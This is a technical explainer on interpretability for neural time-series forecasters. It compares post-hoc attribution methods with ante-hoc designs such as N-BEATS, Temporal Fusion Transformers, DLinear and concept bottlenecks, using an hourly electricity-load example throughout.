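# Post-hoc and ante-hoc interpretability for time-series forecasters, and why attribution often finds only weak effects in multi-step forecasts

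## Forecasting models and what it means to explain one

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators forecast electricity demand so they can match supply to it, and retailers, hospitals and traffic managers make similar forecasts. Much forecasting now uses neural networks, which are often more accurate than older statistical formulas, but people can't tell from a network's parameters why it made a particular forecast. Methods for explaining these forecasts usually score each past value by its influence. When a model forecasts many steps ahead, the scores are often small for every input. They may correctly show that the model relies a little on each input, or they may result from how the method measures influence.

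### The forecasting set-up

A forecaster is a function that takes the look-back window, the last L time steps of C variables, and outputs a predicted value for each of the next H steps, the horizon. One variable at one time step is a cell, so the window has L × C cells. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in the same way for a single variable, but uses H for the length of the history and T for the horizon. Training adjusts the function's parameters until its predictions are close to the values that followed, usually measured by squared error.

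Most current networks predict the whole horizon in one pass. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach partly because step-by-step prediction is slow over long horizons. The older approach predicts one step, feeds the prediction back in as if it were an observation, and repeats. A past value can then affect the nineteenth step through the eighteen before it.

Forecasters often also receive covariates, variables that help the forecast but are not its target. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), the announcement of Google's forecasting model of that name, separates covariates known only for the past, such as the number of people who visited a shop, from those whose future values are known, such as planned promotions and holidays. In its example, the model forecasts ice cream sales from past sales alone and projects the usual weekly pattern. When it also receives the promotion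 calendar, it predicts a rise of about 20% on each promotion day. An explanation that scored only the past sales would miss the reason for those rises.

A point forecast is a single number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast describes a range of possible values. TimesFM-3, for instance, returns nine quantiles per step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Its point forecast is the median, as Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) explain in *Foundation or Formula*.

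Suppose a utility records its load, the total electricity demand on its network, once an hour. Just after the 11 p.m. reading, a forecaster receives the last 96 hourly loads (four full days) and predicts the next 24, so L is 96, C is 1 and H is 24. For 6 p.m. tomorrow, the nineteenth step, it predicts 1,200 megawatts, well above the daily average. We want to explain why this forecast is so high.

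There are several possible answers. Load may have peaked at 6 p.m. on each of the last four days, or a cold spell may have raised load across the entire window. *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Chang and colleagues, 2017) calls using the same hour on earlier days a classical trick of seasonal forecasting, and the example window holds four such readings. Lai and colleagues also found a weekly pattern in electricity consumption, but the example window is too short to include the same day a week earlier. A forecast for Monday made on Sunday night uses load readings from Thursday to Sunday, so anything the forecaster has learned about Mondays can affect the forecast only through a calendar covariate or the shape of the load on those days.

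### Models that people can read and models they cannot

An autoregression predicts a future value as a weighted sum of past values plus a constant. For step h of the horizon,

ŷₕ = bₕ + Σᵢ wₕᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the load in cell i, wₕᵢ is the weight of that cell for that step, and bₕ is the constant. Suppose that only three weights of any size remain in the formula for 6 p.m.: 0.6 on today's 6 p.m. load of 1,250 megawatts, 0.3 on yesterday's 6 p.m. load of 1,200, and 0.1 on the latest reading, 700. With a constant of 20, the forecast is 750 + 360 + 70 + 20 = 1,200. That sum is the whole computation, and anyone can check it. Most of the forecast comes from today's evening peak.

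Even so, the weights describe the formula better than they describe the grid. Load is strongly autocorrelated, meaning each reading resembles the ones just before it and the ones a day earlier. Fitting may give the 6 p.m. reading a large weight and the 5 p.m. reading almost none, although the two carry nearly the same information.

A deep network has no such line to read, because it passes the window through many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear functions between them. The effect of today's 6 p.m. reading therefore depends on the other 95 readings. Wang and colleagues sort current designs into recurrent, convolutional and dense networks and Transformers, with state space models and adapted large language models among the newer additions. Developers pretrain foundation models such as TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and TiRex on many series, and the models then forecast new series without further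 training. Ebrahim and colleagues write that TimesFM-3's 330 million parameters "have no individual interpretation", and that there is nothing to inspect when the model forecasts badly.

Keeping to formulas is sometimes simpler. Ebrahim and colleagues ran TimesFM-3 and several classical methods on 7,200 simulated series with a 12-step horizon. Given at least four seasonal cycles, automatic ARIMA, a classical method that extends autoregression with differencing and past errors, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal series, though an ARIMA process had generated those series, which favours it. But every classical method had a scenario in which its error was at least 2.2 times that of the best method, while TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario.

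Readable models can be much less accurate on real load data. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly load a week ahead for TransnetBW, a German grid operator. Linear regression, the readable model, had a root mean squared error of 554 megawatts, about twice the 263 megawatts of a standard Transformer.

### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

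*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) treats interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active procedure that clarifies how the model works. Work on forecasters follows both approaches. According to *PAX-TS* (2025), researchers either design models that supply an explanation along with the forecast or apply a post-hoc method to an existing model.

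Explanations also differ in scope. The question about tomorrow's 6 p.m. calls for a local explanation, which covers a single forecast from a single window. A global explanation describes how the forecaster behaves in general. For the German load data, Hertel and colleagues combined many local explanations into a global one, in which the past load mattered most, followed by the day of the week and the hour. Local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong. In the global explanation, December lowered the predicted load, probably because industry slows down around Christmas. But in a forecast starting on 1 December 2019, the month raised it. Hertel and colleagues suggest this happened because the preceding week, which the model also received, fell in November.

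According to *L2GTX* (2026), most explanation research on time-series classifiers, which assign a series to a category, has been local. For forecasters, *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) proposes a global explanation that gives the influence of each variable at each lag. A developer could use it to see whether a model has learned momentum (the continuation of recent movement) or mean reversion (a return to the usual level).

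An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to someone who knows the subject. The explanation "Load is high at 6 p.m. because people come home and cook" is plausible for any forecaster, including one that relies on the 11 p.m. reading.

The German load study shows the limits of judging explanations by plausibility. Real data come with no correct explanation to compare against, so Hertel and colleagues judged the results by domain knowledge. The explanations indicated that their own model, SHAPformer, relied mainly on past load, while the standard Transformer, which they explained with two other techniques, relied more on the hour and the day of the week and much less on past load. The two models had almost equal forecast errors, at 266 and 263 megawatts, and Hertel and colleagues grant that a model could reasonably use either kind of cue.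 They take the difference as a sign that the models learned to rely on different inputs. They may be right, but the comparison changed both the model and the explanation technique, and either could be responsible for the difference.

Hertel and colleagues also tested SHAPformer on synthetic data, where they could derive a correct explanation from the process that generated the series. This check is firmer but still imperfect, because an explanation that fits the data can misdescribe the model if the model learned another way to predict the same values. They acknowledge that such a model would call for a different explanation.

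### Attribution, masking and gradients

Attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. In the autoregression above, one natural score for today's 6 p.m. reading is its weight times its value, which is 750 of the 1,200 megawatts. Many methods also give the score a sign to show whether the input pushed the forecast up or down. Since a forecaster has many outputs, a complete attribution is a table with a score for each pair of input and output. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) build such a table in *NVExplain*, linking each past lag to each step of the horizon, and argue that existing post-hoc methods often fail to explain the steps separately.

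Masking replaces an input, runs the forecaster again and records how far the output moves. Most forecasters cannot run with a value missing from the input window, so the masked reading needs a substitute. The measured effect depends on that substitute, even when the model and the masked input stay the same. For example, replacing today's 6 p.m. reading of 1,250 megawatts with 1,000 lowers the autoregression's forecast by 0.6 × 250 = 150 megawatts, while replacing it with yesterday's 1,200 lowers the forecast by only 30.

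A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give the simplest version, which defines an input's importance as the absolute value of the partial derivative of the output with respect to it, |∂ŷₕ/∂xᵢ|. For today's 6 p.m. reading that is 0.6, or 0.6 megawatts of forecast per megawatt of load. This figure is the same for every window in an autoregression, but in a deep network it holds only close to the window in question, and a larger change to the input may have a different effect. Gradients are quick to compute, because one backward pass yields the derivatives of one output with respect to all 96 inputs, while masking the inputs one at a time takes 96 further runs.

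The same cell in one transparent formula has now received scores of 750, 150, 30 and 0.6. All four are correct, and each measures something different. A deep network has no transparent formula to show how such scores are related.

With 96 inputs and 24 outputs, the electricity example has 96 × 24 = 2,304 scores for one variable and one window. The question about 6 p.m. concerns only the 96 scores in one column of that table. Covariates and longer windows quickly enlarge the table. The German load forecasts used 2,184 input values and had 168 outputs, which would make 366,912 scores for one forecast.

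### The datasets that recur

Researchers test forecasters, and explanations of them, on a small set of public datasets. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) still evaluates its model on all four of these:

- ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) holds seven variables, the oil temperature and load measurements of electricity transformers, over two years; ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly, while ETTm1 and ETTm2 have a reading every 15 minutes.
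- Electricity, sometimes called ECL, is the hourly consumption of 321 clients from 2012 to 2014, which Lai and colleagues prepared from the 15-minute readings of 370 clients that Trindade (2015), in *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014*, made public.
- Traffic gives the hourly occupancy of San Francisco Bay Area freeways, as a share between 0 and 1, from 862 road sensors over two years.
- Weather consists of 21 measurements, such as air temperature and humidity, taken every 10 minutes during 2020; *MoHETS* (2026) gives the source as the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry.

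The sampling interval matters when comparing explanations across these datasets. A window of 96 steps covers four days of Electricity or Traffic, one day of ETTm1 and 16 hours of Weather. For the first eight hours of the horizon, a Weather forecaster with that window cannot use the reading from the same time the day before, because it lies outside the window. The number of variables also matters, because a forecaster that takes in and predicts all 321 Electricity clients, with the same 96 input steps and 24 output steps, produces about 237 million input–output pairs to score.

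## What separates post-hoc from ante-hoc explanation

To explain a forecast of 1,200 megawatts for 6 p.m. tomorrow, an analyst can examine the trained network from outside (post-hoc), or a developer can build a different network that people can understand directly (ante-hoc). The choice affects how far people can trust the explanation, but the difference is less clear-cut than the two names suggest.

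### The two definitions

A post-hoc explanation is the output of a procedure that takes a trained forecaster as given and leaves it unchanged. Ante-hoc interpretability comes from restricting the architecture before training, so that the forecaster computes its forecast from the same quantities that serve as the explanation. With f for the forecaster and x for the look-back window, a post-hoc method returns E(f, x), and f would make the same forecast if nobody had ever run E. An ante-hoc forecaster has the form

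f(x) = g(e(x))

where e(x) is the native explanation and g is a step simple enough to follow. In the autoregression for 6 p.m., e(x) is the list of contributions (750, 360, 70 and the constant 20), and g adds them up. Altering any item on the list would alter the forecast.

Most authors use the terms more loosely. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses "intrinsic" for ante-hoc, and others write "inherently interpretable". *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that no formal definitions exist. *PAX-TS* lists probabilistic forecasting as a way to make forecasts inherently explainable. A band of quantiles shows how uncertain the forecast of 1,200 is, but it gives no reason for the evening peak, so it is not a native explanation in the sense above.

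### Four hard cases

Attention weights used as scores for input cells are post-hoc attributions that still need checking, even though they look like a native explanation. A Transformer uses attention to combine information across time steps. It takes a weighted average of internal vectors, one for each position in the window, using non-negative weights that add up to one. Suppose a trained Transformer gives the position of today's 6 p.m. reading a weight of 0.5. That weight exactly describes the vector's share in this averaging step, but earlier layers may already have mixed other readings into the vector, so much of its information could have come from yesterday. Madsen and colleagues raise this objection against attention in recurrent networks, and it also applies to Transformers.

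In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested such scores on models that classify text. They found alternative attention weights that focused on entirely different words but gave effectively the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little. The results were better for simple models that average their inputs without mixing them first, which fits the account above. The dispute isn't settled, since *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) also cites work in which attention gave robust explanations in certain cases. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) also requires a faithful explanation to identify whether an input pushed the output up or down, which a weight that is never negative can't show.

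A linear forecaster that uses the whole window is clearly ante-hoc. It has 96 weights and a constant for each future hour, or 2,328 parameters for the full day. Whether a person can understand it depends on the kind of transparency required. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges. The linear forecaster does well on the last two but less well on simulatability, because few people could follow 96 products at once. Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

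Shapley values computed on an additive model are post-hoc and nevertheless exact. A Shapley value gives each input its share of the output. The method starts with every input at its replacement value, restores the real values one at a time, records how far each restoration moves the output, and averages over all possible orders. An additive model is a sum with one term per input, so each restoration moves the output by the same amount in every order. Take the autoregression with its three readings and a replacement value of 1,000 megawatts for each:

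- today's 6 p.m. reading: 0.6 × (1,250 − 1,000) = 150
- yesterday's 6 p.m. reading: 0.3 × (1,200 − 1,000) = 60
- the latest reading: 0.1 × (700 − 1,000) = −30

The total of 180 equals the gap between the forecast of 1,200 and the 1,020 that the formula gives when all three readings are 1,000. The procedure could have run on any forecaster and did not use the formula, yet it recovered the formula's own terms, shifted by the choice of replacement value. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call such information endogenous because it comes directly from a transparent model and uses that model's own features. Exogenous information, by contrast, comes from a separate explanatory model or a different representation of the data. They think this difference in origin matters more than whether the explanation came after training.

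Probes show that access to a model's internals doesn't make an explanation ante-hoc. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known property of the input, such as whether the day is a holiday, from a larger model's internal vectors. Probing a foundation model reveals far more of it than masking its inputs does, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, rightly list probes as post-hoc. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the forecast depends on it. The 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues cites experiments on language models in which probes of untrained networks found linguistic properties just as well as probes of trained ones. Forecasters probably have the same problem, because the average of a window is easy to recover from almost any transformation of it, including one with random weights.

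Some models fit neither definition. A developer can keep the architecture unchanged but randomly remove parts of the input during training, so that the model can cope with masked inputs later. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a separate approach. The explanation still comes from an outside procedure, but the developer has prepared the model for it.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Much of the debate goes back to Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), which argues that people should use interpretable models instead when the stakes are high. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice, medicine and credit, so each of her premises needs to be tested for forecasting.

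Rudin first questions the fidelity of post-hoc explanations, meaning how closely they match the black box. She defines an explanation as a surrogate, a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A perfect surrogate would make the black box unnecessary, so any useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust any given explanation.

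For a forecast, disagreement between a surrogate and the forecaster is a matter of degree. Suppose the forecaster predicts 1,200 megawatts, which is 180 above a reference value of 1,020, and the surrogate predicts 1,170. An explanation of that difference based on the surrogate leaves 30 megawatts, or a sixth of it, unexplained.

This premise does not apply to masking and gradients, because they run the forecaster instead of imitating it. If replacing today's 6 p.m. reading lowers the forecast by 150 megawatts, that drop is the forecaster's own response. Rudin criticizes these methods for a different reason, which is that they leave out too much. She shows that saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, can look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The equivalent in forecasting would be a map that highlights the same readings for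 the 6 p.m. peak and the 3 a.m. trough.

Rudin next argues that a surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. With load data, it is also easy to mistake the surrogate's inputs for the model's, since a surrogate could rely on the 5 p.m. reading where the forecaster uses the 6 p.m. one, and their forecasts would hardly differ.

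An interpretable model, by contrast, provides an explanation that is faithful to what it computes, but only for the part that the designer has restricted, which in neural networks is often not the whole model. *ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) forecasts with a weighted sum of learned typical curves, such as a holiday pattern with morning and evening peaks. Anyone can follow the sum, but the weights come from a network that mixes all the input variables and is as hard to read as any other. Peng and colleagues also argue that ante-hoc models are better suited to regression tasks, including forecasting, because masking makes it hard to quantify each input's effect on a real-valued output. They infer this from one masking method, which is weak evidence for a general rule, though the difficulty they describe is real.

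The most contested premise is that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Rudin makes this claim most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, where she has good examples. A list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. She argues that computer vision models can also gain some interpretability without losing accuracy, and cites networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned prototypes and roughly match the accuracy of the original black boxes. Her more general argument is a hypothesis about the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that predict a given dataset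 about equally well. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Rudin's case is strongest for structured data, and a look-back window only partly fits that description. Each cell has a unit and a time, but the window as a whole is a raw signal, and Rudin names sound files among the data for which the choice of algorithm does matter. The forecasting evidence is mixed. Linear regression had about twice the error of a Transformer on the German load data, which counts against her premise, though she would answer that one linear regression is not the best possible readable model. Two other results support her. Automatic ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 on simulated seasonal series, and Peng and colleagues report that ProtoTS had a squared error 48.3% below that of the best earlier model on LOF, a dataset they released with it. Her premise is plausible for some forecasting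 problems but unproven as a general rule.

### When the forecaster has to stay

The Rashomon argument is a problem for anyone who needs to understand a particular forecaster, because if many equally accurate models rely on different inputs, the readable one may rely on inputs that the deployed one ignores. Suppose the utility has already bought power based on the 1,200-megawatt forecast. A new model can't explain why the old one predicted that figure. In their survey, Madsen and colleagues similarly value post-hoc methods for legal proceedings and banking audits, which examine models that are already built.

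Rudin concedes that replacing a black box with an interpretable model can take considerable computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts who can do it. She answers that in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more. Madsen and colleagues are less hopeful and describe companies that must choose between simple models and more accurate pretrained ones. Replacement is harder still for a utility that uses a foundation model, since it has usually not trained any model itself.

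Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, keep the original forecaster and explain it post hoc. They used AutoGluon, which combines models as different as ARIMA and Chronos, to forecast daily Walmart sales 28 days ahead for 70 store-department combinations. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls, gave unstable results on the combined model. They therefore trained a surrogate made of decision trees to reproduce its forecasts and computed Shapley-based scores on the surrogate.

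Zhao and Ma tested the scores by planting an artificial feature with a known effect, retraining the surrogate, and comparing its scores for that feature with the known effect. The correlation was 0.961. This is good evidence that the scores can recover an effect the surrogate has learned, but much weaker evidence about AutoGluon, because they retrained only the surrogate. They also warn that the test covers one feature's main effect and not interactions.

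Zhao and Ma's choice of inputs raises Rudin's objection again. The surrogate uses different features from AutoGluon's, and they gave it few past values to avoid diluting the scores. That makes the explanation easier to read, but the scores are larger partly because fewer inputs share the effect. AutoGluon may well rely a little on each of many past days.

### Transparent is not the same as understood

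Sokol and Vogt agree with Rudin that high-stakes decisions call for models whose form respects the constraints of the domain, but they deny that this is enough. A decision tree is transparent at any size, but a person can understand only a small one, and a sparse linear model doesn't help if its inputs are the unlabelled outputs of another network. Even small models can mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users tended to pick the feature at the top of a decision tree as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

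How well someone understands an explanation depends on what they already know. An engineer may be content with 96 weights, while a control-room operator wants to hear that yesterday's peak was high. Simplifying an explanation for the operator, by extracting a short rule from a large tree or the five largest terms from a linear forecast, happens after training. Sokol and Vogt point out that this blurs the line between ante-hoc and post-hoc. They also find native explanations harder to adapt to a new audience because the model determines their form.

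Correlated inputs make the weights even harder to interpret. Rudin notes in an appendix that when features are highly correlated, least squares can produce very different linear models with exactly the same performance. One model might give the 6 p.m. reading a weight of 0.6, while another might give the 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. readings 0.3 each. Rudin considers this instability an advantage because experts can choose the model they find most sensible, but it only helps when an expert is available.

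### Structural and semantic opacity

A person can also follow every calculation and still not know what the quantities mean. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call this semantic opacity in *Position: Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, and they distinguish it from structural opacity, the difficulty of following the computation itself.

They imagine an engineer who monitors a machine with a network that predicts failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature is above a critical threshold), thermal stress (accumulated exposure to heat) and degradation (the wear that stress causes). The network works with hidden vectors that correspond to none of these. A complete record of its arithmetic would not help the engineer decide whether to shut the machine down.

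The remedy they propose is semantic alignment, which they define in two parts. The first concerns variables. At each time t the model encodes its observations into a state Uₜ and from this computes a state Zₜ₊₁ for the next step. Let Oₜ be overheating as the engineer understands it, and Sₜ₊₁ the thermal stress that follows for the next step from the same observations. The model's variables align if

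P(Uₜ = Oₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1 and P(Zₜ₊₁ = Sₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

at every time t. The second condition has no counterpart for still images or tables. Without it, a variable that starts out as thermal stress could drift into something else as the model steps forward.

The other part of the definition concerns mechanisms, the relations between variables. A mechanism aligns if the user considers it admissible. The engineer, for example, might admit only mechanisms in which more stress never reduces wear. A model can meet one part of the definition without meeting the other. If a dense network connects temperature, stress and degradation, the engineer can read all three values but cannot tell how one affected another. A linear system such as zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ may satisfy every physical constraint even though no one can interpret z.

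Their example design compares the temperature with a threshold to detect overheating, estimates stress with a convolutional network, computes future stress and degradation from the current stress, and adds up the results to predict failure. Training uses labels for the concepts as well as the outcome. An engineer could then correct a wrong stress value, and the correction would carry through to later steps. But the network that estimates stress remains structurally opaque. The definition also requires exact equality with probability one, which no trained estimator is likely to reach, so it is more useful as a target than as a test.

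De Felice and colleagues answer four objections:

- Post-hoc explanations are enough. They reply that such explanations expose computations or sensitivities and leave the user to translate them into domain terms, with no guarantee that a translation exists.
- Transparent mechanisms are enough. They accept this only where the inputs already are the concepts that people reason with.
- Alignment costs accuracy. They call the trade-off overstated and cite concept-based models that matched black boxes on static tasks. Where the concepts miss something, an unrestricted side path can restore the accuracy, but they acknowledge that information can then bypass the concepts and make corrections less effective.
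- Labels for concepts cost too much. They suggest that language models could supply labels and that experts could label only every nth time step.

The replies on accuracy and labelling are weakest for forecasting because the evidence comes mainly from images and language. De Felice and colleagues themselves call the extension to time series an open problem.

The reply about mechanisms matters most for the load example. The inputs there have a meaning, so an operator can see from a linear forecaster which hours contributed to the forecast, but not whether a cold spell did, because no single input represents a cold spell. If cold weather raised the load throughout the window, its effect is spread over as many as 96 small contributions, and the attribution may show only weak effects where the operator would name a single strong cause.

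Both post-hoc and ante-hoc explanations can therefore have or lack semantic alignment. Koopman models, which are ante-hoc, learn a hidden space in which the dynamics are linear, but the coordinates of that space generally have no meaning. N-BEATS, a forecaster that can build its output from trend and seasonal parts, comes closer, though De Felice and colleagues object that these parts are generic statistics and not necessarily the concepts an expert uses. On the post-hoc side, a language model can write that a cold spell raised demand without any connection to what the forecaster computed. The last step of the failure model only adds up overheating, stress and degradation, so Shapley values computed on that step would give a post-hoc explanation that is exact for it and in the engineer's own terms.

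### What each approach needs and guarantees

Post-hoc methods differ widely in the access they need. In their survey, Madsen and colleagues order them from methods that only run the model, to methods that need training data or gradients, to methods that need every weight and operation. A utility that buys forecasts through a web service can usually mask inputs but can't compute gradients or train probes.

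Both post-hoc and ante-hoc explanations need checking. *AnchorMoE* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, criticises post-hoc methods for depending on unreliable external tests of faithfulness. But Madsen and colleagues quote a warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim" until someone verifies it. They suggest running post-hoc methods on ante-hoc models, since agreement between the two explanations supports both.

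| | Post-hoc | Ante-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Forecasts alone for masking; gradients or internal vectors for other methods | Control of the architecture before training |
| Retraining | None for the forecaster; surrogates and probes are extra models to train | A new forecaster |
| Computing cost | One backward pass for the gradients of one output; 96 extra runs to mask each reading once | Little or nothing extra per forecast; training can be harder |
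| Guaranteed | The forecasts and their accuracy stay the same | The forecast follows from the native explanation through the readable step |
| Not guaranteed | That the scores describe what the forecaster computes | Accuracy, a readable path from the inputs to the native explanation, or a user who understands it |

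## How interpretable forecasters are built

Ante-hoc forecasters have the form f(x) = g(e(x)) and differ in their native explanation e(x). It can be a trend curve and a seasonal curve, a matrix of weights, a blend of typical days, or a few stretches of the look-back window. In nearly all of them, an ordinary neural network produces e(x), so only the last stage, g, is interpretable.

### Trend and season as separate outputs

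Researchers worked out most of the options between 2019 and 2024. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, restricted the shape of the forecast. Their network is a chain of blocks. Each block passes its input through four fully connected layers to get a few coefficients, which then multiply fixed curves. A trend block uses powers of time, and a seasonal block uses waves:

trend(t) = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + …

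season(t) = Σᵢ [aᵢ cos(2πit) + bᵢ sin(2πit)]

Here t runs from 0 to almost 1 over the horizon, and the polynomial has a low degree, such as 2 or 3. The forecast is the sum of the curves from all the blocks. Each block also approximates its own input, subtracts the approximation, and passes the remainder to the next block. The trend blocks come first, so the seasonal blocks work on what is left after the trend is subtracted.

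For tomorrow's load, a user might see a smooth trend of 1,020 megawatts at 6 p.m. and a daily wave that adds 180. The user could not tell which of the 96 readings produced either number, because the fully connected layers mix them all. The split between trend and wave is also partly a convention, because a cubic trend can follow much of the evening rise over a single day and may include some of the peak.

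The restriction reduced accuracy very little. On M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series, the readable version had a symmetric percentage error of 11.174, against 11.168 for a version that learned its own curves. The gap was wider on a smaller set of tourism series, at 18.97 against 18.47 on a similar measure. Both versions were scored on the median forecast of 180 networks. The trend and seasonal components add up exactly to the forecast in each network, but not necessarily in the combined forecast, because the median of 180 totals need not equal the median trend plus the median season.

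*Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extended N-BEATS with a component for covariates and improved on it by nearly 20% in forecasting electricity prices. In the load example, this component could give a temperature forecast its own curve.

### Weights on variables and hours

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, left the output free and restricted two of the steps that combine information inside the network. The Temporal Fusion Transformer first combines variables. At each time step t, it gives every variable j a weight vₜⱼ and takes the weighted average

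zₜ = Σⱼ vₜⱼ zₜⱼ

where zₜⱼ is a vector computed from variable j alone. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

Later, an attention layer averages across time steps. Ordinary attention has several heads working in parallel, and each head transforms the vectors in its own way before averaging them, so equal weights in two heads can refer to different content. Lim and colleagues made all the heads share one transformation W, which allowed them to average the heads' weights Aₘ into a single matrix:

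output = [(1/M) Σₘ Aₘ] V W

where M is the number of heads and V holds the vectors for the time steps.

A user can therefore read one weight per variable and one per past hour. Lim and colleagues collected the variable weights over whole test sets to get a global explanation. For electricity consumption, the hour of the day had more weight than past consumption.

Much of the computation happens outside these two averages. A recurrent network between them mixes information from different hours before the attention weights are applied, and more nonlinear layers follow, so the usual objections to attention weights apply too. The weights also have no unit, so you can't tell from a weight of 0.4 on temperature how many megawatts the temperature contributed.

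Lim and colleagues found that replacing the variable-selection network with fixed trainable weights raised the loss on the 90th-percentile forecast by about 4% on average. This is evidence that adapting the weights to each window improves the forecast, but it does not show that making the weights readable does.

### A single linear map

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, restricted the entire computation. Their simplest forecaster is

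ŷ = Wx

where W has one row for each future step and one column for each past step. Every variable uses the same W. Their better-known version, DLinear, first smooths the window with a moving average A and then applies separate weights to the smoothed series and to the remainder:

ŷ = W₁Ax + W₂(x − Ax)

*EMForecaster* (2025) points out that DLinear is linear because each of these operations is linear. Its true weights are therefore W₁A + W₂(I − A), where I is the identity matrix. Plotting W₁ or W₂ alone gives the wrong weight for today's 6 p.m. reading, because that reading also enters the moving averages of the hours around it.

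Another version, NLinear, subtracts the latest reading from the window and adds it back to the forecast. The effective weights for each future step therefore add up to one, so adding 100 megawatts to every reading in the window adds 100 megawatts to every forecast. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) shows how several kinds of normalisation narrow what a linear forecaster can represent.

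All the arithmetic in these models is visible. But DLinear applies the same weights to every window, so it cannot give more weight to yesterday's peak in one week and to the latest reading in another.

In 2022 that hardly seemed to matter. On most of nine public datasets, the linear models had errors 20–50% below those of FEDformer, the best Transformer forecaster in the comparison. On Electricity with a 96-step horizon, DLinear had a mean squared error of 0.140, compared with 0.193 for FEDformer. However, the Transformers were weak baselines. On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every Transformer that Zeng and colleagues tested.

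### Named concepts inside a Transformer

A concept bottleneck is a layer that represents quantities with names, so that the rest of the model has to work from them. van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, added one to Autoformer, a Transformer that separates trend from season. They divided one layer into three components. Training pushes one component to resemble the output of a simple autoregression and another to resemble the hour of the day, while the last component is free to represent anything. The loss is

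L = (1 − α) L_forecast + α [1 − (1/c) Σᵢ CKAᵢ]

where c is the number of concepts and α, set to 0.3, balances accuracy against resemblance. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, is a similarity score between 0 and 1. It is high when two representations treat the same pairs of examples as alike, even if one is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. van Sprang and colleagues also removed the shortcut that would have let information bypass the layer.

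The user can decode each component separately to see the forecast it would give on its own. On the Electricity dataset, the autoregressive component produced a regular daily pattern, and the free component captured faster movements such as a low second peak.

The user can also repair a component. Van Sprang and colleagues fed the model timestamps shifted by up to 23 hours, then replaced the hour component's activations with the correct ones. This brought the error close to its original level for every shift when the bottleneck was in a feed-forward layer, but made the forecasts worse for small shifts when it was in the attention heads.

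Requiring resemblance restricts a component only weakly, though. The component meant to match the autoregression reached a similarity of only 0.58 in the attention version and 0.61 in the feed-forward version, so it probably also carries other information. The layers before and after the bottleneck are as opaque as in any Transformer.

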